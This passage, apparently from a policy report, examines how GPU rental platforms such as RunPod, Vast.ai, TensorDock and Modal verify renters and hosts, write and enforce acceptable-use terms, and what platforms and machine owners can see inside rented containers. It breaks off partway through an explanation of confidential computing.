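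When a customer requests higher limits, a company may also ask what the machines are for. DigitalOcean's request form has a field for the reason. Vultr, another cloud provider, asks for a clear explanation of the intended use, and its staff review every request by hand, along with the customer's past usage and payments. A reviewer could in principle notice a worrying answer, but the customer may leave out anything worrying. At RunPod's current prices, someone who wants one node to run one very large model doesn't need to request a higher limit.

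### Why hosts face stricter checks

RunPod's documentation, as it stood in April 2026, required all Community Cloud hosts to complete KYC. RunPod also required larger providers to sign a provider agreement and a service-level agreement, which sets out how reliable their machines must be. This applied even to an individual with a few graphics cards. (A proposed edit to RunPod's documentation would delete the host pages, so the rule may no longer be on public view.)

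The companies behind Secure Cloud face more checks. Before accepting a new partner, RunPod reviews its business health and past performance. RunPod requires each partner to have at least 100 kilowatts of GPU servers; 100 kilowatts is enough for at most about 140 H200s. The partner must also hold at least one recognised security certificate, have guards on site day and night, and keep RunPod's machines in a locked rack or cage. RunPod reviews the logs of who has been near the machines.

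Vast.ai treats its two kinds of host differently. According to its *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, it audits the data-centre partners in its Secure Cloud and compiles documents on each one's ownership structure, identity and source of funds. Checking the source of funds, meaning where the business's money came from, is a standard part of anti-money-laundering checks. Partners must also be certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and sign a data-processing agreement.

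For an ordinary host on Vast.ai, "verified" means that someone has tested the machine for reliability. Clore.ai uses the word similarly, and an "unverified" server there is one whose hardware the company hasn't confirmed. Neither label is about the owner's legal identity.

Platforms check hosts mainly to protect renters' data. RunPod bans hosts from inspecting what renters run and immediately removes any that do. The ban depends on identity checks (KYC), which make removal a stronger deterrent by making it harder for a host to return under another name.

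Platforms also check hosts because hosts, unlike renters, receive money, and payment companies generally have to know whom they are paying. If a marketplace paid hosts without checking them, a thief could list a machine, rent it with stolen cards and collect the proceeds.

Customers also want platforms to check hosts. A hospital or bank that rents GPUs has a compliance department, and Vast.ai offers to show such departments its partners' certificates. Strict host checks therefore help a platform sell to customers who spend a lot. No comparable group wants strict renter checks. Hosts have some reason to want them, since an attack launched from a rented machine may appear to come from the host's own internet connection. But hosts get paid when their machines are busy, so they too have a reason to want platforms to accept renters.

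Renters seldom learn who their host is, although Nanos and colleagues note that on Vast.ai they can track a particular data centre by its ID number. The platform is often the only party able to know both the renter and the host, but it has put much more effort into learning about one than the other.

### When the account holder is not the user

Every check described so far applies to the person or company that holds the account. If somebody else is using the GPU, even a strong check on the account holder may not help.

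If a renter uses a stolen card and the bank approves the charge, the card check has succeeded, but the platform's records lead to the victim. An investigator who later wanted to know what the machine had been running, and for whom, would start with the wrong name. The real cardholder eventually disputes the payment and the bank reverses it (a chargeback), so the platform loses the money for GPU hours already used. RunPod uses Stripe's Radar software to catch such payments early. An older version of RunPod's help page *Manage Payment Card Declines* warns that the processor may block a user's cards because of that user's risk profile, for example after earlier disputed payments. These tools look for patterns typical of thieves and can stop a theft without identifying anyone. A photograph of the customer holding an ID is much better suited to this case, because it lets the platform compare the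 person with the name on the card.

Resale can also hide a renter's identity from the GPU's owner, even when nobody lies. Customers of dstack's service, dstack Sky, rent GPUs that other cloud companies supply. The customer registers with dstack, promises to give accurate information and buys credit, while the company that owns the GPU deals with dstack. That company could fully verify dstack's identity and ownership and still know nothing about the person whose model is running. RunPod's data-centre partners are in a similar position. Each company in such a chain knows its immediate customer, so identifying the end user depends on how carefully the company that deals with them checks.

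When researchers rent computing through a university, the university may know far more than the platform about who is using the account. UBC ARC (2023), the research computing service of the University of British Columbia, requires a campus login from anyone who uses its RONIN cloud platform, and a researcher must request a guest login for any outsider. Users connect through the university's network, and the university may log their connections, their activity and the files they transfer. A company selling computing to such a university might see only one large customer, but the university could trace a session to a particular student. If a laboratory instead shares one password to a RunPod account on the professor's card, the platform runs the same checks and again sees one customer, but there may be nobody who can tell which student was logged in.

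Even when a company account has only one user, the platform may not know who that person is. AWS advises businesses to register a corporate phone number, so that the company keeps access to the account when an employee leaves. The phone check then links the account to the company, not to the engineer who uses the machine. The Department of Commerce's proposed rule defines a customer as the individual or entity that contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account, which here is the company. The company's beneficial owners are the people who control it or own a large share of it, so an ordinary engineer is not one of them. A platform could follow these definitions without learning the engineer's name, though it would know which company to ask.

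### Fraud, sanctions and misuse

Platforms might check a renter for three purposes. Fraud prevention ensures that the platform gets paid and keeps out people who open accounts in bulk. Sanctions screening compares customers with government lists of people, companies and places that a business may not deal with. Misuse prevention tries to stop renters from using the machine to harm others. A check that works well for one purpose may be nearly useless for another.

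| Check | Fraud prevention | Sanctions screening | Misuse prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | A little | No | No |
| Phone number | Slows bulk sign-ups | A country code at most | A lead for investigators |
| Payment card | Yes, its main use | Partly, through the bank | A lead, unless the card is stolen |
| Crypto processor's check | A little | Yes, if it verifies identity | A lead, held by the processor |
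| Government ID | Yes | Yes, for individuals | Some deterrence and a verified name |
| Business verification | Yes | Yes, including owners | Shows what kind of organisation is asking |
| Spending limit | Yes, caps losses | No | Only if someone asks about the use |

Companies that explain their sign-up checks mostly cite fraud. AWS asks for a credit card to secure the account and "prevent fraud". DigitalOcean cites spammers and bots. Latitude.sh cites "abuse", a broader term that in the hosting business usually covers spam and network attacks, so its check has some connection with misuse.

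A cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later, but a confirmed crypto payment is very hard to reverse, and RunPod doesn't refund credit. A platform that cared only about getting paid would therefore have less reason to identify someone paying in crypto than someone paying by card. When a processor asks a crypto customer for ID anyway, it is more likely trying to prevent money laundering and sanctions violations than payment disputes.

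Platforms often rely on renters' own word for sanctions screening. According to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, RunPod's users must declare that they are not on the US Treasury's sanctions lists and not located in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea. If RunPod discovers that a declaration is false, it has grounds to close the account. Payment companies add some screening. Coinbase, for instance, tells merchants who get a server error to check that the request isn't coming from a sanctioned country.

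These methods reveal little about who owns a company, which has recently become more important. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A subsidiary in Singapore can have a local email address, phone and bank card, so probably only verifying the business would reveal its parent.

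Misuse is the hardest of the three to address at sign-up, because an identity document can't show what the renter intends to do. A biologist who wants help with a vaccine and someone who wants help with a poison may both have valid passports and working payment cards. A verified name might still deter the second person, who would know that the police could trace the account, and it would give investigators a lead. To tell the two apart before any harm was done, a platform would need to know something about what the machine was running.

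## What the terms of service forbid and how they are enforced

A renter who opens an account with a GPU platform accepts a contract that lists forbidden uses. RunPod lists them in its terms of service, and so does Vast.ai, according to *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)*, the company's index of its own website. Other companies keep a separate acceptable-use policy. Most of the rules are typical of web hosting. They deal at length with spam, viruses and obscene material, and only a few mention AI.

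### Illegal use, attacks and mining

The broadest rule is that renters must obey the law. RunPod's renters agree that they "will not use the Site for any illegal or unauthorized purpose" (ConductAtlas, *Prohibition on Illegal Use of Site*, 2026) and that their content will not violate applicable law (ConductAtlas, *User Content Must Not Violate Applicable Law*, 2026).

These two clauses let RunPod act against anyone it catches committing fraud or distributing child sexual abuse material, without needing a separate rule for each crime. They help much less when someone is planning harm but hasn't yet broken a law. For example, asking a model how a pathogen spreads is usually legal, whatever the person plans to do with the answer.

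Rules against network abuse are more specific. RunPod bars renters from uploading viruses and anything else that disrupts its website or service for other people, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Uploading Malware or Spam* (2026). That rule mainly protects RunPod and its customers. TensorDock, a marketplace with independent hosts, also protects outsiders. Its *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024) bars renters from breaking into any system, "whether owned by TensorDock, a host, or a third party", and from running open proxies or Tor exit nodes, which pass strangers' traffic to the internet through the host's connection.

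Many platforms ban cryptocurrency mining, in which GPUs validate transactions and earn new coins. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) bans it completely. Fluidstack, another GPU cloud, forbids "the mining of any cryptocurrency without the prior written consent of Fluidstack" in its *Acceptable Use*, and TensorDock also allows mining only with permission. Mining is legal in most countries, so this rule protects the platforms more than the public. GPUhub, a GPU cloud for students and researchers, explains in its *Anti Mining Agreement* (2025) that mining strains its machines and takes them away from research. Fraud is probably also a problem. Mining would seldom earn back the full price of renting a GPU, so a miner on a rented GPU may well be using free credit or a stolen card.

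### Forbidden content and barred countries

RunPod's content rules go well beyond the law. Its list of unauthorised content, in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories in Service* (2026), includes alcoholic drinks, games of chance and "pornography or graphic adult content, images, or other adult products". Read literally, the list would bar a wine merchant from using a rented GPU to write tasting notes. It looks like boilerplate for websites where users post content. ConductAtlas found the same type of clause at 238 of the 343 platforms it follows, including the streaming service Paramount+.

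Modal prohibits content with "false, misleading, or deceptive statements". Language models often make factual mistakes, and Modal warns in the same agreement that AI output may be inaccurate. Read literally, nearly every customer who runs a chatbot breaks the rule. Modal surely doesn't apply it that way, but the rule is broad enough for the company to find a breach in almost any account it wants to suspend.

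Other rules depend on where the renter is or whom they work for. RunPod's sanctions clause also excludes companies owned or controlled by someone in an embargoed country. According to ConductAtlas, the clause covers the government of Venezuela too, including "any person or entity employed" by one of its agencies, which on its face excludes a teacher at a Venezuelan state school.

Thunder Compute, a smaller GPU cloud, doesn't serve 18 countries and territories, including Brazil, Kenya and Mexico. Only four of the 18 are on RunPod's list of embargoed places, so sanctions can't explain most of Thunder Compute's list. People in any of the 18 can write to the company to discuss alternatives.

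### Rules that mention AI

GPUhub has one of the few rules written with generative AI in mind. Renters who want to make a program on their machine reachable from the internet must accept GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement* (2025), which forbids "generating pornographic, violent, or other illegal content using AI technology". The rule covers text, voice, images and video. It applies only to this feature, so it doesn't cover private use of a model on the same machine.

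The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Mithril, a GPU marketplace, requires customers to obey the law, including laws "specific to artificial intelligence or machine learning". The rule will therefore cover new AI laws as legislatures pass them, without Mithril having to rewrite it. Google applies its cloud policy to customers who use its services for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

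Under Modal's terms, customers acknowledge that AI output may be offensive or even pose "a threat to public safety", and they accept sole responsibility for checking it before they publish or rely on it. This clause covers AI tools that Modal itself provides, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a customer installs in a container. Modal's general rules on illegal and harmful content still apply to that customer.

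All these clauses concern what a model produces or what someone does with it. The model's developer may have further rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it studied published lists of prohibited uses in their terms of service or model licences. A renter who downloads a model under such a licence promises the developer, not the platform, to avoid those uses.

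### Responsibility for whatever the machine runs

Platforms also make the account holder answer for everything that happens on the account. Under TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024), customers are "solely responsible for any activity" on their accounts. RunPod's renters must indemnify the company, according to ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service*, which means a renter has to cover the cost if an outsider makes a claim against RunPod because of something the renter did.

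RunPod limits what it owes a renter to $100 or six months of payments, whichever is less. If a company spent about $51,800 to rent eight B300s for a month and lost its work because RunPod closed its account by mistake, it could recover at most $100 under that limit. Modal limits what it owes to twelve months of fees.

The value of an indemnity depends on whether RunPod can find the renter and collect the money. If a renter it knows only by an email address and a crypto payment causes a million dollars of damage, RunPod has a contractual right to compensation but may never find the person who owes it. The same clause is worth a lot when the customer is a hospital or a software company.

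### Five sets of rules compared

The table compares the acceptable-use rules of four GPU clouds and of Modal, a serverless service. GPUhub's row covers only programs that renters expose to the internet.

| Company | Does it restrict which model may run? | Does it forbid a model with its safeguards removed? | Does it name weapons or cyberattacks? | Does it promise monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
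| TensorDock | Only through intellectual-property rules | No | Cyberattacks | No, but it may investigate |
| Fluidstack | Only through intellectual-property rules | No | Cyberattacks | No |
| GPUhub | No | No | Password cracking and programs that attack others | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Only through intellectual-property rules | No | Malware and terrorism; weapons only for Google Maps | No |
| Modal | Only through intellectual-property rules | No | Denial-of-service attacks and malicious code | No |

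The intellectual-property rules would catch someone running weights stolen from a company that had kept them private. Otherwise a renter may run any model.

Two clauses come close to a rule on model safeguards. Google forbids customers to "evade filtering capabilities", but only those of its own services, which don't include a downloaded model's refusals. Fluidstack bans attempts to "circumvent any security controls or mechanisms". A lawyer could stretch that to cover retraining a model to stop refusing, but the clause appears among rules on passwords and network scanning, so it more likely concerns computer security.

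A clear ban on models with their safeguards removed would be hard to write. Developers often publish base models, early versions not yet trained to refuse anything, and researchers use them routinely. These have no safeguards to remove. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. A platform that banned models for refusing too little would need a test for how much refusing is enough, and its customers would have to run that test on every model they loaded.

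The lack of an explicit weapons ban probably matters less than it seems, because other rules prohibit much of the same conduct. Google bans promoting terrorism and violence. Fluidstack bans any use that "harms or may endanger minors or any other person", which would cover someone working out how to make a poison even if they had not yet committed a crime. Modal's rules depend much more on whether the content or activity is illegal, so it would have a weaker case against the same customer. An explicit ban would also give staff a specific rule to cite when they question a customer.

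### How a platform learns of a breach

Many breaches are discovered only if somebody complains. RunPod gives outsiders email addresses for reporting abuse and copyright violations. It replaced these and other email addresses throughout its terms on 31 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service* (2026). It has also changed its postal address for formal notices twice. The terms are still dated 24 March 2026, so anyone who saved the old details can't tell from the date that they are obsolete.

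US law lets a copyright owner send an online service a formal notice asking it to take material down. If RunPod forwards such a notice, the renter must "immediately disable or remove access to such content", according to ConductAtlas. Leaving the removal to the renter makes sense because the renter controls what is in the container.

Complaints help enforce the terms when misuse has a victim who can trace it. A spam filter records the address a message came from, and a company under attack can see which machines are attacking it. When someone privately reads a model's answers, nobody else sees anything to report, and the platform may have no way of noticing the misuse by itself.

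The rules mention automated detection less often. GPUhub may watch usage patterns for signs of mining. It also promises to "actively utilize technical means to monitor" whatever renters expose through its public port, and it can suspend renters who refuse an inspection. Using the public port also requires real-name authentication, so GPUhub should be able to identify the renters it reports to the police.

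TensorDock commits to much less. It reserves the right to investigate breaches but has "no obligation" to do so, and it may intercept a customer's traffic if someone is using its services to break the rules. The company can therefore act on a serious complaint and ignore a trivial one. Having no obligation may also protect TensorDock in court, since a company that promised to monitor everything could face claims over whatever it missed.

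### Suspension, deletion and coming back

The companies differ most in how much warning they give. Modal notifies a customer before suspending access and allows time to fix the problem, unless there is an emergency. Nebius, another GPU cloud, may suspend a customer and delete their content immediately, without notice, for illegal, harmful or fraudulent activity. TensorDock can suspend or terminate service, or remove data, at its discretion, even if the customer broke a rule by accident or someone else broke it without the customer's permission.

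Advance notice protects honest customers from mistakes. Without it, a business that runs its main product on a rented node could lose a day's sales because of one false complaint. But notice also gives a dishonest customer time to copy files elsewhere, so Modal's exception for emergencies is important. Immediate deletion can also hinder investigators by destroying evidence of what the customer was doing.

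GPUhub suspends access first, then notifies a renter it suspects of mining cryptocurrency within 24 hours. A renter who breaks the rules for public services may have to delete or change content before GPUhub restores access. The renter keeps paying in the meantime. TensorDock's staff review appeals, and the company may reinstate a customer who fixes the problem and agrees to follow the rules.

RunPod forbids customers to open another account after a suspension or termination "for any reason", even under "a fake or borrowed name", according to ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination* (2026). This would include a suspension over a billing mistake. TensorDock has a similar ban but lets people it has removed return with its written consent. Thunder Compute allows each user only one account.

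These bans work only if the platform recognises the person, and an email address and a payment don't necessarily show that a new customer is a former one. But once RunPod learns that an account belongs to someone it has banned, the rule lets it close the account without showing any new misuse.

Even a perfectly enforced ban keeps a customer off only one of hundreds of platforms, and these rules don't require a platform to warn its competitors about a customer it has removed. TensorDock's terms allow it to report suspected violations to the police or "third parties", which could include another platform, but don't require it to.

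### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

In their acceptable-use policies, TensorDock, Fluidstack and Google Cloud do not promise to publish how many complaints they receive or how many customers they suspend. Model developers, who can read the prompts on their own servers, were not much more open in 2023. Of the ten that Stanford CRFM studied that year, only three explained how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any reason for enforcement actions.

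Most disputes between a platform and a renter are also unlikely to appear in court records. RunPod requires individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case, unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days. TensorDock also requires arbitration, and generally neither side may reveal even that a case took place without the other's consent. The public might therefore never hear that a customer had challenged their removal from TensorDock for misusing a model. A criminal case would be more visible, but prosecutors have no particular reason to mention where the defendant rented a GPU.

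The number of public cases is therefore a poor measure of misuse. A low number could mean that few people misuse rented GPUs, or that many do and nobody notices. Public cases will tend to involve spam, network attacks and illegal websites, because those have outside victims who complain. Someone who used a model to plan a crime would appear in the count only if the police later found the account.

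### A security researcher with an unrestricted model

A researcher might rent a node and load a large model that someone has retrained to stop refusing requests, to measure how often it can write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). None of the five companies in the table has a rule against the model itself, but the exploits might break their rules.

Fluidstack forbids customers to "create" or "store" malicious code and makes no exception for research, so saving one working exploit to disk could be a breach even if the researcher never ran it. Google bans distributing viruses, so a researcher who kept the samples private would be less likely to break its terms. TensorDock exempts malware that has a "dual-use purpose", meaning a legitimate use as well as a harmful one, and these samples seem to fit that description.

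But TensorDock also requires written permission for any "security or malware research" on its service. The researcher has to ask first, while someone who runs the same model to write crime fiction does not. In practice the rule mostly burdens honest people, because a criminal would need permission too but wouldn't ask for it. It does give TensorDock a record of who its security researchers are, which could help it judge a later complaint.

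GPUhub's rules are a poor fit for security research. GPUhub restricts its public-port feature to research but bans "any password cracking or decryption activities" there, with no exception for researchers. The ban covers not only theft but also testing whether a model can help guess weak passwords, which is a common and useful kind of security research.

### A lawful adult-content service

Platforms differ on whether a company may rent a GPU to offer erotic stories written by an open-weight model, even if its customers are adults, no real person appears in the stories, and the business is legal where it operates.

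TensorDock bans sexual material that involves minors or is shared without the consent of the people depicted. Google similarly bans child sexual exploitation and non-consensual explicit imagery. Neither rule covers the story service. Modal prohibits "indecent or obscene material", and "indecent" could easily include erotica. Fluidstack expects content to meet standards of "decency" that it sets itself, though it promises to be reasonable. GPUhub words its rule as if pornography were always illegal.

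RunPod bans pornographic content "submitted to the Service". A story that a model writes inside a rented container and sends straight to a reader is arguably never submitted to RunPod, but the company could argue equally well that everything on its machines counts. A cautious business would ask RunPod before building on it, because a suspension would take the business's whole service offline and RunPod's rules would forbid it to open another account.

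This business could avoid trouble by choosing TensorDock or Google Cloud. The content rules therefore depend more on what each company is willing to be associated with than on how dangerous the material is. Each company applies the same content rules to a small model as to the most capable one available.

### A renter whose own users break the rules

A start-up runs a chatbot on a rented node and sells access to 5,000 people. One of them uses it to write convincing messages for a bank scam. The start-up didn't know, but the platform's contract is with the start-up, not the scammer.

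Some platforms would object to the chatbot before any scam took place. GPUhub lets renters run a service on its public port only for their own use and forbids them to share the link. TensorDock's customers confirm that they are not buying computing for "resale or use by another entity". Modal forbids customers to give third parties "direct access" to its service, but it probably permits a chatbot, because users reach the start-up's program and never log in to Modal. Fluidstack bans hosting for third parties but also makes its customers responsible for moderating data from their "end users", so it evidently expects customers to have end users.

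Where the chatbot is allowed, the start-up has to police its use. Google tells customers not to let their end users break its rules. It makes sense to give the start-up this duty because it runs the software that receives the prompts, so it can keep logs, add a filter and close one person's account. If the platform suspends the start-up over one user, it also cuts off the other 4,999.

The outcome depends heavily on each platform's suspension rules. Modal would normally give the start-up a chance to remove the scammer and carry on. Nebius could suspend the start-up and delete its content at once. If the scam's victims made a claim against RunPod, the start-up would have to cover it, even though only the scammer meant harm.

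## What the platform and the machine's owner can see

Most of a platform's rules concern what renters do inside their containers, so enforcing them depends on how much of a container anyone else can see. A company may be technically able to read more than its contracts allow, or more than it actually reads. For example, someone who lists a gaming PC on RunPod's Community Cloud can open a renter's files, but RunPod's terms forbid it. Renters have almost no way of finding out whether any host has ever done so.

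### Who is able to read what

The table covers only what each party is technically able to see. For a model API, "platform" means the company that provides the model, and "host" means whoever owns its machines.

| Information | Peer-owned machine | Data-centre machine | Serverless container | Model API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform |
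| Container image, template and launch settings | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Disk size and download volume | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Network addresses contacted | Host; platform probably | Host; platform probably | Both | Both |
| GPU telemetry | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Files on disk | Host; platform probably | Host; platform probably | Both | Both |
| Memory | Host; platform probably | Host; platform probably | Both | Both |
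| Prompts and outputs | Host; platform probably | Host; platform probably | Both | Both |

Every item in the table is visible to the platform, the machine's owner or both. The "probably" entries are inferred from how platforms work. A platform's software starts and stops containers on the host's machine, and software with that much control can normally read them too, but platforms seldom publish how far their access goes. RunPod also requires its data-centre partners' servers to accept remote logins, so RunPod's staff can presumably log in.

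Account records are the platform's best source for identifying a renter. RunPod's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company may hold names, billing addresses, phone numbers, order histories, IP addresses and approximate locations. A host needs none of this to run a container. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) reserves the right to compare customers' details to find people who use several accounts. Vast.ai also keeps a history of changed details, and some information after an account closes, which could help it recognise a customer it has removed.

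The platform has to know which container image to start. The launch settings, called environment variables, often include passwords or the token for downloading a model, and the host can read them too. If a renter starts a plain container and types the model's name into a terminal later, the name won't be in the launch settings, but the files on the disk will still identify the model.

The platform knows the size of the disk because it bills for storage. The host can see how many bytes arrive and which addresses the container contacts. Downloads from Hugging Face are encrypted in transit, so someone watching the network would learn that the machine had contacted Hugging Face but not which file it had fetched.

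GPU telemetry is easy to collect. RunPod's data-centre partners must install NVIDIA's DCGM, a tool that can report each GPU's memory use, temperature and power draw. These measurements may help someone guess which model is running, but they don't contain any of the text it processes.

### Why a container is open to the machine's owner

Vast.ai runs each client's work in an "unprivileged" Docker container, according to its *Security FAQ*. "Unprivileged" means that a renter with administrator rights inside the container doesn't have them over the whole machine. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network access. The kernel gives each container its own view of the machine, called a namespace, so a program in one container can't list the programs in another or open their files. A kernel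 feature called cgroups limits how much processor time and memory each container can take.

The kernel keeps containers separate, and the host controls the kernel. A container is a group of ordinary programs running with some restrictions. An administrator of the host can see those programs in the machine's full list of running programs, find the container's files in a folder on the disk, copy a program's memory, or open a command line inside the container. None of this requires breaking in, because administrators use the same tools to repair machines.

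The inference engine receives each prompt as text in the computer's ordinary memory, converts it to tokens, and later puts the reply together there, so reading the prompts doesn't require access to the GPU's memory.

Lium, a GPU marketplace, warns renters in *Pod Security* that the provider of a standard node can read their files, environment variables and memory. It tells them never to put database passwords, private keys or proprietary model weights on one. Vast.ai says that protection from providers "varies significantly" and that individual hosts may have less formal security than data centres. An administrator at a certified data centre has the same technical power over an ordinary container as a hobbyist does, so the variation must lie in how carefully hosts guard their machines and how much they have to lose.

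Modal separates its customers more strongly. It uses either gVisor, which puts an extra layer of software between a container and the kernel, or microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. Both make it harder for a customer's code to escape and attack the machine or another customer, but they do little to protect a customer from whoever runs the machine.

People who run the largest models have less reason to worry about other customers. RunPod's *Keeping Data Secure* says that a typical machine has four to eight GPUs and that a running Pod doesn't share its GPUs. Someone who rents all eight probably shares the machine only with its host.

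### What disk encryption protects

RunPod encrypts all stored data by default. This protects the data if a drive is stolen or discarded, but the machine has to decrypt files while a program is using them. Lium's *Encrypted local volumes* explains that a host can read an encrypted volume while the renter's container is running, or capture the key.

When RunPod introduced encrypted volumes, Lu (2022) wrote in *Encrypted Volumes on Runpod* that the company would manage the keys for customers who used its website, while those who used its API could choose their own. A renter's own key protects the data from someone who obtains only the drive. The host can still capture the key, because it has to reach the host's machine to unlock the volume.

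Encryption also slows the disk. Lium measured about 38% less throughput in one test, which could be a nuisance when loading a very large model. Encrypting published weights does little except hide which model they are, but encryption may be worth the delay for a renter's documents or privately fine-tuned weights.

Deleting data is a simpler protection. According to Vast.ai's *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025), the company deletes an instance's data when the renter deletes the instance, but a stopped instance keeps its data on the disk. Deletion can't undo any earlier copying.

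### Prompts and logs in serverless services

In a serverless service, requests usually reach the container through the platform's own systems. Whether the platform stores them can depend on the product. Modal keeps the inputs and outputs of its Functions for up to seven days, but with its Servers, Endpoints and Model APIs, it passes requests straight to the container and never writes them to disk.

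Platforms also collect logs of whatever a program prints while it runs, such as error messages, so that customers can find out what went wrong. RunPod keeps the logs of its serverless endpoints for 32 days. Modal keeps container logs for one day on its Starter plan and 30 days on its Team plan. Hugging Face doesn't store the requests sent to its managed endpoints but keeps logs for 30 days, according to its *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation*. Verda, another GPU cloud, keeps raw container logs indefinitely, even after the customer deletes the deployment.

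A customer who chooses a service that doesn't store prompts can still leave copies of them in its logs. This happens if the customer's program prints each request, as developers often have it do during testing. Modal warns customers about this, and Verda points out that the customer's program determines what goes into the log. Even a log without prompts will often identify the model, because engines such as vLLM normally print its name when they start.

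Renting an ordinary Pod doesn't avoid this completely. RunPod lets customers stream a Pod's container and system logs through its API, so anything the program writes to those logs also passes through RunPod's systems.

Some model API providers also check the content itself. DigitalOcean doesn't keep prompts from batch jobs for later use, but it does keep policy-violating content for up to a year as evidence for law enforcement, so it must have some way of examining what customers send.

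### What the contracts allow

The strictest limits apply to hosts. According to an undated copy of RunPod's FAQ, its ban on inspecting what renters run also covers renters' "usage patterns", which a host can learn from network traffic and power draw without opening a file. Lium's *Rental Workload Privacy* has a similar rule, in force since 19 August 2026, that permanently bans any host who inspects or copies a renter's data.

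If a host breaks the rule, the renter may have little recourse against the platform. In a Community Cloud clause of its terms, RunPod says it "has no responsibility for the actions of Hosts", according to ConductAtlas. Suing the host would also be difficult, because the renter probably doesn't know the host's name.

Data-processing agreements, which European law requires when one company handles personal data for another, limit what the platforms themselves may do with that data. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* takes effect when a customer accepts the terms of service. It allows Vast.ai to process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. RunPod's *Data Processing Agreement* has similar limits but binds the company only after the customer signs it and submits it through a separate website, which someone renting a Pod for an evening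 almost certainly wouldn't do.

Both agreements cover only personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, such as a customer list. They usually don't cover a model's weights.

RunPod's agreement also has a large exception for "Performance Data", which includes automatically generated log files, metadata and telemetry. RunPod may use this data for its own purposes, including investigating "fraud, spam, or wrongful or unlawful use" of its services. The contract therefore protects the contents of a customer's files much better than it protects Performance Data.

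Customers who sign the agreement still may not learn which companies handle their data. The agreement describes Secure Cloud data centres as approved "sub-processors" (companies that process data on RunPod's behalf) and refers to an attached list of sub-processors. The list includes suppliers such as AWS, Stripe and Cloudflare but has no entry for the Secure Cloud data centres. RunPod may identify some sub-processors only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

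RunPod's terms divide responsibility for data security between the company and the customer (ConductAtlas, *Shared Responsibility Model for Data Security*). RunPod protects the infrastructure, including the hardware and the network. The customer protects the data, "both at rest and in transit", as well as the software and its security settings. This division is normal for a cloud company and makes sense for problems such as a badly chosen password. It works less well against a dishonest host, because data encrypted at rest and in transit is still readable in memory, and an ordinary renter has no way to encrypt the memory.

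RunPod reserves the right to access files in a renter's storage and disable public access to them if it receives a copyright notice or becomes aware of a possible infringement, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Compliance and Content Disabling*.

### What anyone does read

RunPod says that its staff "don't peek" at customers' data and that it doesn't actively monitor workloads on Secure Cloud. The second assurance doesn't cover Community Cloud. An earlier version of Modal's security page promised that the company would "never access or use" customers' source code, inputs, outputs or stored data. The current page gives retention periods instead.

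Vast.ai argues in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that hosts have "limited incentive" to read clients' data. A host takes time to earn verified status and could lose it, and finding something valuable in a stranger's files takes effort. This argument is reasonable for a host reading thousands of documents by hand, but much weaker for passwords and cryptocurrency keys. These have recognisable formats, so a simple program could search every container for them with almost no effort.

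Vast.ai also cites a six-year record without a major incident. That record is limited evidence against snooping, because a host can copy a container's memory without leaving a trace inside the container. A renter might suspect something only if a stolen password was used elsewhere, and even then the password could have been stolen in many other ways.

Audits give some reassurance about data centres and the platforms' own staff. RunPod has an ISO 27001 certificate, valid from August 2026, but explains that it covers the company's system for managing security and not any individual product. RunPod's data-processing agreement lets a customer request evidence of compliance once a year. A customer who can document that the evidence is insufficient may carry out an inspection at their own expense, though few people renting a single node would do this.

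### How privacy promises limit the detection of misuse

A hospital that rents GPUs wants a promise that nobody will read its patients' records. The platform can't tell which customers are honest when they sign up, so the same promise also covers someone using a model to plan a crime.

A RunPod host who notices odd activity and looks into it breaks the platform's rule for hosts, even if the suspicion is correct. To report the renter, the host would have to admit to a violation for which RunPod removes hosts. Lium tells hosts to contact its team before touching a renter's workload, so a worried host there has someone to ask.

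If Vast.ai searched every container for signs of misuse, it would process some customers' personal data without those customers' instructions, which its agreement forbids unless the law requires it. A tool that could read every container could also copy trade secrets, and attackers would have good reason to target it.

RunPod's exception for Performance Data gives it more scope to investigate. Telemetry and metadata could show that an account used eight GPUs all night after downloading 1,560 GB, but not whether the renter asked the model about vaccines or poisons. It is less clear whether the exception covers text that a renter's own program prints to a log, because the definition refers to data "automatically generated by the Service".

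Both platforms have more freedom to disclose account records. Vast.ai's privacy policy lets it disclose personal information when it thinks this is appropriate for investigating illegal activity, and RunPod's has a similar provision. The police could therefore find out who paid for a machine more easily than they could find out how it was used.

Platforms also differ in how long they keep records. If investigators approached RunPod six weeks after an incident, the endpoint logs would be gone. Modal deletes a Starter customer's container logs after a day but keeps metadata about the customer's apps and containers for as long as the account exists.

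### How confidential computing works

An ordinary container relies on rules that a dishonest host could break. With confidential computing, the processor and GPU themselves protect a workload while it runs, so the machine's owner can't read it. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes the H100 as the first GPU with this protection. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, also have it.

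The process has five steps:

1. The host switches the GPU into confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from reading its memory, and the hardware protects data travelling between the processor and the GPU.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and assigns the GPU to it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. A host who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

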